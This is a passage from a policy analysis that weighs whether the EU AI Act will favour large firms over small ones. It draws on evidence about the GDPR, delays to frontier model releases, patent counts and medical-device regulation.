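The AI Act does regulate one input, the data used to build high-risk systems. That data must be representative of the people on whom the system will be used. A vendor with thousands of customers may already hold such data, while a small competitor may have to buy or collect it under the GDPR's restrictions. This requirement is probably the most direct way the AI Act could reproduce the GDPR's effect on data-driven firms.

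Although Wolff and colleagues think the two laws are different kinds of law, they draw lessons from the GDPR for enforcement. Many of the largest GDPR fines punished data breaches, which were already illegal under the previous directive, so Wolff and colleagues expect regulators to be slow to enforce rules that are entirely new. They also suggest that authorities may prefer to pursue AI companies under the GDPR, because it is easier to show that a company had no legal basis for using personal data than to show that it managed risk badly. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority used the GDPR to block ChatGPT for four weeks. If Wolff and colleagues are right, the GDPR may continue to affect competition in AI more than the AI Act does.

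They wrote mainly about the Parliament's draft of June 2023. That draft would have required all developers of "foundation models" (roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose models) to assess and reduce risks. A developer that sold access to its model would also have had to help customers manage their risks for as long as the service ran, unless it handed over the model with extensive information or restricted the service so that customers could comply without its help. The final Act requires risk assessment only for models with systemic risk, which is easier on small developers. It also lets the Commission demand information, evaluate models and order changes, which addresses part of the concern about enforcement. Self-assessment remains, and no authority checks in advance a provider's claim that a listed system is not high-risk.

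Siegmann and Anderljung also compared the draft Act with the GDPR, but they wanted to know whether EU rules on AI would spread abroad. They list four similarities:

- The laws apply to many of the same companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.
- Both regulate technology sold to consumers.
- They have similar regulatory targets.
- Machine learning often uses the kind of data that the GDPR protects.

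The last similarity matters most for entrenchment, because a firm that trains on personal data must pay to comply with both laws. We can't infer anything about smaller rivals from the overlap in large companies. The point about consumers is weak for the high-risk tier, where organisations usually buy the hiring and credit-scoring systems.

Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that the analogy was very informative. Two of their reasons are that the GDPR reaches unusually far outside Europe, and that it gives countries an incentive to adopt similar laws by letting data flow to them more freely. Neither affects how small firms fare against large ones inside the EU. Their third reason, which is partly relevant, is that companies tend to apply the GDPR worldwide because compliance is mostly a fixed cost and because data collection comes so early in production that running two versions is expensive.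 They think this is less true of other AI rules. If the AI Act's costs are less fixed than the GDPR's, it should hurt small firms less, although a new quality-management system is also a large fixed cost.

Someone who thinks the GDPR evidence does carry over could reply that the AI Act is also partly a rights law. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) call the law a hybrid of product safety and fundamental-rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. Kaminski and Selbst also point to parts of the Act that depart from the product-safety model. The rules for general-purpose AI drop the conformity assessment. The drafters also added an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights and a right to an explanation of some AI decisions, after the EU's data-protection regulators criticised an early draft for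 neglecting the people affected.

These additions matter less for competition than for legal theory. The rights assessment falls on deployers, mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers, many of which are large. Individuals can complain to an authority under the Act, but it gives them no right to sue an AI provider, whereas the GDPR also lets them take a company to court. A small provider's main costs therefore come from the Act's product-safety rules, which have no close counterpart in the GDPR.

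Product-safety law can itself be hard on small firms. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology industry association, warned that applying the EU's product-safety approach to AI would be challenging for most companies, "particularly smaller software providers". The association has an interest in lighter rules, but its warning is plausible because many software firms have never had to prepare a conformity assessment. The AI Act could therefore entrench large firms even if it is nothing like the GDPR. Better evidence on that would come from a law such as the EU's medical-device rules, which also require firms to show compliance before they sell.

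## What the evidence says on the points that divide them

Both sides mostly accept that the GDPR hurt small firms more than large ones, but the studies behind this claim have problems.

### How firm the GDPR findings are

Most of the studies compare firms under the GDPR with firms elsewhere, before and after May 2018. Johnson explains why this comparison is difficult. The law became enforceable across the whole EU at once, so any other shock to Europe's economy after that date can look like an effect of the law. The law also affected some firms in the comparison group, because American firms that sell to Europeans have to comply and some multinationals applied the new rules worldwide.

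The resulting bias can be in either direction. Comparing Europe with America understates the GDPR's effect if the law also hurt American app start-ups, as one study in Johnson's review suggests. The comparison overstates the effect if investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, because it then counts the same money twice, as a European loss and an American gain. The 26.1% shortfall in venture deals is therefore a rough figure, even if the GDPR did reduce deals.

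Uneven compliance is a more serious problem. In a 2018 survey, most firms said they were not yet compliant at the deadline. In some industries, ignoring parts of the law was profitable. Johnson cites research in which advertising prices doubled when advertisers could recognise a user across websites, and suggests that strict compliance could cost some firms more than the maximum fine. Enforcement also varied between countries.

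The studies therefore measure the GDPR as firms obeyed it and authorities enforced it. A small effect could mean that the law is mild or that firms ignored it, and a large effect could come from one strict national authority or from overcautious lawyers rather than from the law's text. So we can't infer from them what full compliance with the GDPR would cost a small firm, let alone full compliance with a different law enforced by different authorities.

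The GDPR's measured effects on small firms may well be lower than the effects of full compliance, since small firms are the least able to afford it. The AI Act could be harder to ignore, because a provider of hiring software needs documentation and a CE mark, and a corporate customer can ask to see both. Outsiders can rarely check how a firm handles data.

The GDPR also removed some of the data researchers would use to study it. Visits, page views and sales recorded by Adobe's website analytics fell by about 12% after the GDPR, but some of the missing visitors had only refused tracking and still used the sites. This problem mainly affects studies of web traffic. It has little effect on studies that use company accounts or investment deals, which produced several of the main findings on small and young firms.

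*Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) reviews the research on innovation and finds serious flaws in some of the best-known papers. Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that the GDPR caused a third of Android apps to leave the Play Store. Google was purging low-quality apps and changing its review process around the same time, Apple's store saw no comparable exodus, and Europe provided less than 18% of the Play Store's app revenue.

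Martin and von Grafenstein also reject the cloud-computing study by Demirer and co-authors, which inferred a tax on data from the fact that European firms cut storage more than processing. The GDPR regulates processing too, so they see no reason why it should have made storage relatively more expensive. The largest cutbacks were among manufacturers, which is unexpected for a law about personal data. And American investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, which could explain much of the gap in cloud use. The 25% figure for the smallest firms comes from the same calculation, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears. But the growth in American AI investment doesn't obviously explain why the estimated cost was highest for small firms, so the pattern by size may be more reliable than the estimates themselves.

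Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects at most, but concluded that the GDPR is significantly harming innovation on balance. Part of their evidence comes from surveys of German businesses by ZEW, an economic research institute. In 2019, 35% of firms said that the GDPR had complicated innovation, and fewer than 5% said that it had helped. An analysis of the ZEW data found no fall in total innovation up to 2020, but a shift away from new kinds of product. Sales from "radical" innovations fell by 0.9% while sales from incremental ones rose by 1.8%, and smaller and younger firms drove the change. These effects are small, but Martin and von Grafenstein argue from later surveys that they have probably grown.

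They add that nobody has systematically tested whether restricted access to data or burdensome compliance causes most of the harm. This is the most important gap for predicting the AI Act's effects.

There is some evidence for each mechanism. When one well-known company asked its customers to renew their consent, 72% agreed to some data collection but only 3.5% agreed to sharing with third parties, and newcomers often depend on such sharing. On compliance, nearly 80% of German companies had not fully implemented the GDPR after six years, and a similar share called legal uncertainty a key challenge.

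Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, reviewed research up to March 2022 and found it scattered and uncoordinated. But company accounts, investment deals and surveys, which have different weaknesses, all suggest that small or young firms did worse. The evidence favours the critics fairly strongly on the direction of the GDPR's effect, but there is much less evidence on its size and almost none on its cause.

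### What has delayed AI models in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the AI policy research centre GovAI, comes closest to comparing the two laws on the same products. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge why some arrived late in Europe or not at all.

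Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 releases, so the total of 68 cases seems to count the EU and the UK separately. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. Another nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Markeviciute writes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that companies often name the AI Act when they hold products back, but GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed any of these models.

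So far this favours those who say the two laws work differently, but only weakly, because the AI Act has had little chance to show an effect. The duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ends. The high-risk duties did not apply at all.

The GDPR delays also became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests this may be partly because regulators had clarified how data protection law applies to language models. If so, the AI Act could cause similar delays while its rules are still unclear.

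Evidence of delays is also not evidence of entrenchment. All four companies are among the largest developers, and the study includes no small ones for comparison. Meta had the highest rate of delays, at about 26% of its releases in the EU. When Meta holds back a model, a European competitor gains some time, which is the opposite of entrenchment, but a start-up that wanted to build on the model loses out. That loss depends on whether the company delays access for developers. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it was the top-ranked model, but European developers could build on it as soon as American developers could.

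The UK's data protection law is still broadly similar to the GDPR, yet the study found that its rate of delays was about a third lower than the EU's. GovAI attributes this to EU authorities enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to say how it applied to language models. The difference amounts to only about 15 releases, and companies may have had other reasons to treat the two markets differently. But if GovAI is right, similar laws can have quite different effects depending on who applies them. How the Commission's AI Office applies the AI Act could then matter more to developers of general-purpose models than how closely the Act resembles the GDPR.

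### Patents after each law

Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, studied both laws the same way, by counting applications to the European Patent Office in the field each law targets. For the GDPR, they used computer security and cryptography, and compared 2015–17 with 2019–22. For the AI Act, they used core AI techniques such as neural networks, and compared 2016–20 with 2021. They then repeated the comparison with what they call high-quality patents, those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three.

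| Growth in patent applications | EU | United States | EU lead (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy, all patents | +22.6% | +47.4% | −24.8 |
| Privacy, high-quality patents | +70.9% | +44.2% | +26.7 |
| Core AI, all patents | +97.9% | +78.6% | +19.3 |
| Core AI, high-quality patents | +126.7% | +104.9% | +21.8 |

With the quality filter, the EU was ahead after both the GDPR and the AI Act. Without it, the EU appeared to fall behind after the GDPR and pull ahead after the AI Act. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that neither law suppressed innovation.

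The AI Act result can't support that conclusion. They date the law to April 2021, when the Commission proposed it, more than three years before it entered into force. They have only one year of data from that point, and no firm had to comply with anything during it. They also compare that year with the average of the previous five, which would show a large increase in any fast-growing field. If European AI patents had grown by 28% every year from 2016 to 2021, the comparison would show a rise of about 98%. Steady growth of 23% a year in the United States would show a rise of about 78%. The reported figures are almost exactly the same, so they are what we would expect if the proposal had made no difference.

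They also compared the EU with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries that tracked the EU before the law and stands in for an EU without it. After the GDPR, the share of privacy patents was 4.6 percentage points lower in the real EU than in the synthetic one, which was 70% United States and 30% Japan. After the AI Act proposal, the share of AI patents was 3.8 points higher in the real EU. To test whether such gaps could arise by chance, they repeated the exercise as if each of the eleven comparison countries had passed the law instead. The p-values were 0.25 for the GDPR and 0.58 for the AI Act, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so although the two estimates have opposite signs, neither is distinguishable from noise.

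The quality filter has a different weakness. It selects patents that involve several countries, and these are not necessarily good patents. If it treats EU members as separate countries, a joint application by a French and a German firm passes, but one by two Californian firms does not. Growth in the filtered EU count could then partly reflect more cooperation between EU members.

The choice of field is a problem for the GDPR result too. The GDPR increased demand for privacy and security tools, so patents for those tools might rise even if the law harmed the app developers and advertising firms that use personal data. Tomić and Dragičević also cannot separate the AI Act's effect from that of the subsidies that accompanied it, because the two were almost perfectly correlated.

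This study gives neither side much support. Even a flawless patent study would be weak evidence on whether large companies are becoming entrenched, because patents could rise while small firms disappeared. A large company can file hundreds of applications a year, while a ten-person maker of hiring software may file none.

### Medical devices as a guide

Medical devices are at the strict end of product-safety regulation, but they offer the best evidence on how such rules affect small firms.

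The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a quality-management system and a conformity assessment, as the AI Act does. *A Business Model Framework for Software as a Medical Device Startups* lists setting up, maintaining and certifying that system among the main costs for makers of medical software. Products above the lowest risk class also need an outside assessor, and clinical studies can be expensive. Under the AI Act, a provider of hiring software has to build the quality-management system but does not need an outside assessor or a clinical study.

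Many manufacturers say they have cut back. In an EU-commissioned survey about this regulation and its sister law on diagnostic tests, 57% of respondents had reduced their range of devices and 24% had stopped producing devices for the EU market, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *Survey confirms the EU's regs are inhibiting innovation in the EU* (McCarty, 2026) describes a Commission study, possibly the same one, in which small and medium-sized companies were withdrawing products and some were leaving the EU. Companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and a survey like this has no comparison group.

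Large firms have retreated as well. According to *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques*, major American manufacturers withdrew thumb, wrist and elbow implants from Europe, and large manufacturers became nearly 50% less likely to launch new devices there first. Small manufacturers changed their launch plans less, perhaps because they had no alternative market. A large firm that abandons a niche could leave room for a small one that can afford the certificate.

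According to an industry report covered in Dental Tribune's *Manufacturers and associations call for changes to EU medical device regulation*, Germany has lost more than 10,000 device makers since 2014, most of them micro and small firms. This is weak evidence about the law because the count starts three years before the EU adopted the medical device regulation and seven years before it applied.

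The best study of entry comes from the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) examines what happened when the FDA moved established types of device to a lower class, using similar types that it did not move as a comparison.

Moving a device type from Class III, which requires clinical trials, to Class II increased entry by firms with no previously approved device tenfold. Entry by firms that already had an approved device of another type rose fourfold. Moving a type from Class II to Class I, where manufacturers mainly have to register, tripled the number of new entrants and had no effect on entry by established firms. Patenting rose most among small firms and those with little regulatory experience. A later version of *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2025) reports the same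 pattern.

These multiples start from very low numbers. Fiedler points out in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* that the move from Class III to Class II added 2.3 new devices a year per type, from a base of 0.5. Only about 30% of these added devices, or roughly 0.7 a year, came from new entrants. Established firms supplied the rest, though newcomers gained more in proportion.

The US rules were also far more expensive than the AI Act is likely to be for most providers. Rogers cites average costs of $24 million for Class II clearance and $75 million for Class III approval. The Class II figure is more than fifty times the highest estimate for a new quality-management system under the AI Act. Class II clearance also delayed sales by ten months on average, whereas under the AI Act a hiring-software firm that assesses itself doesn't have to wait for an authority's approval.

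American liability law also complicates the comparison. In the period Rogers studied, FDA clearance generally protected manufacturers from lawsuits over product defects, and devices moved to Class I lost that protection. Large firms had more to lose from lawsuits, because a small firm can go bankrupt before paying much in damages. Some of the small firms' advantage after those moves may have come from liability rather than lower compliance costs. The moves from Class III to Class II are better evidence of the effect of compliance costs, because both classes were generally protected.

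One of Rogers's explanations is that firms get faster at meeting regulatory requirements as they gain experience, and that this knowledge seems to stay inside the firm. The same should apply to the AI Act. A company on its twentieth high-risk system would then spend less on compliance for that system than a company on its first, even if the law treats them identically.

Certification can also help small firms by giving buyers a reason to trust a company they don't know. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared device regulation in the EU and the United States. They found signs that stricter American testing produced valuable information about quality, though testing also makes entry slower and more expensive. For the established devices that Rogers studied, the expense and delay seem to have outweighed any such help to newcomers. A self-assessed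 CE mark is probably a weaker signal of quality than FDA approval.

Product-safety law is a better guide to the high-risk rules than the GDPR, but it doesn't appear to burden small firms less, so this evidence moderately supports the critics' prediction. For hiring software, the effect is likely to be much smaller than in Rogers's study. For AI in medical devices, which already need outside assessment, it could be closer to what that study found.

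Clear guidance can reduce the disadvantage. The economist Ariel Stern studied nine types of medical device for which the FDA published its evaluation procedures. Approval times for later entrants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Harmonised standards could help small providers in a similar way under the AI Act, if the standards are ready in time.
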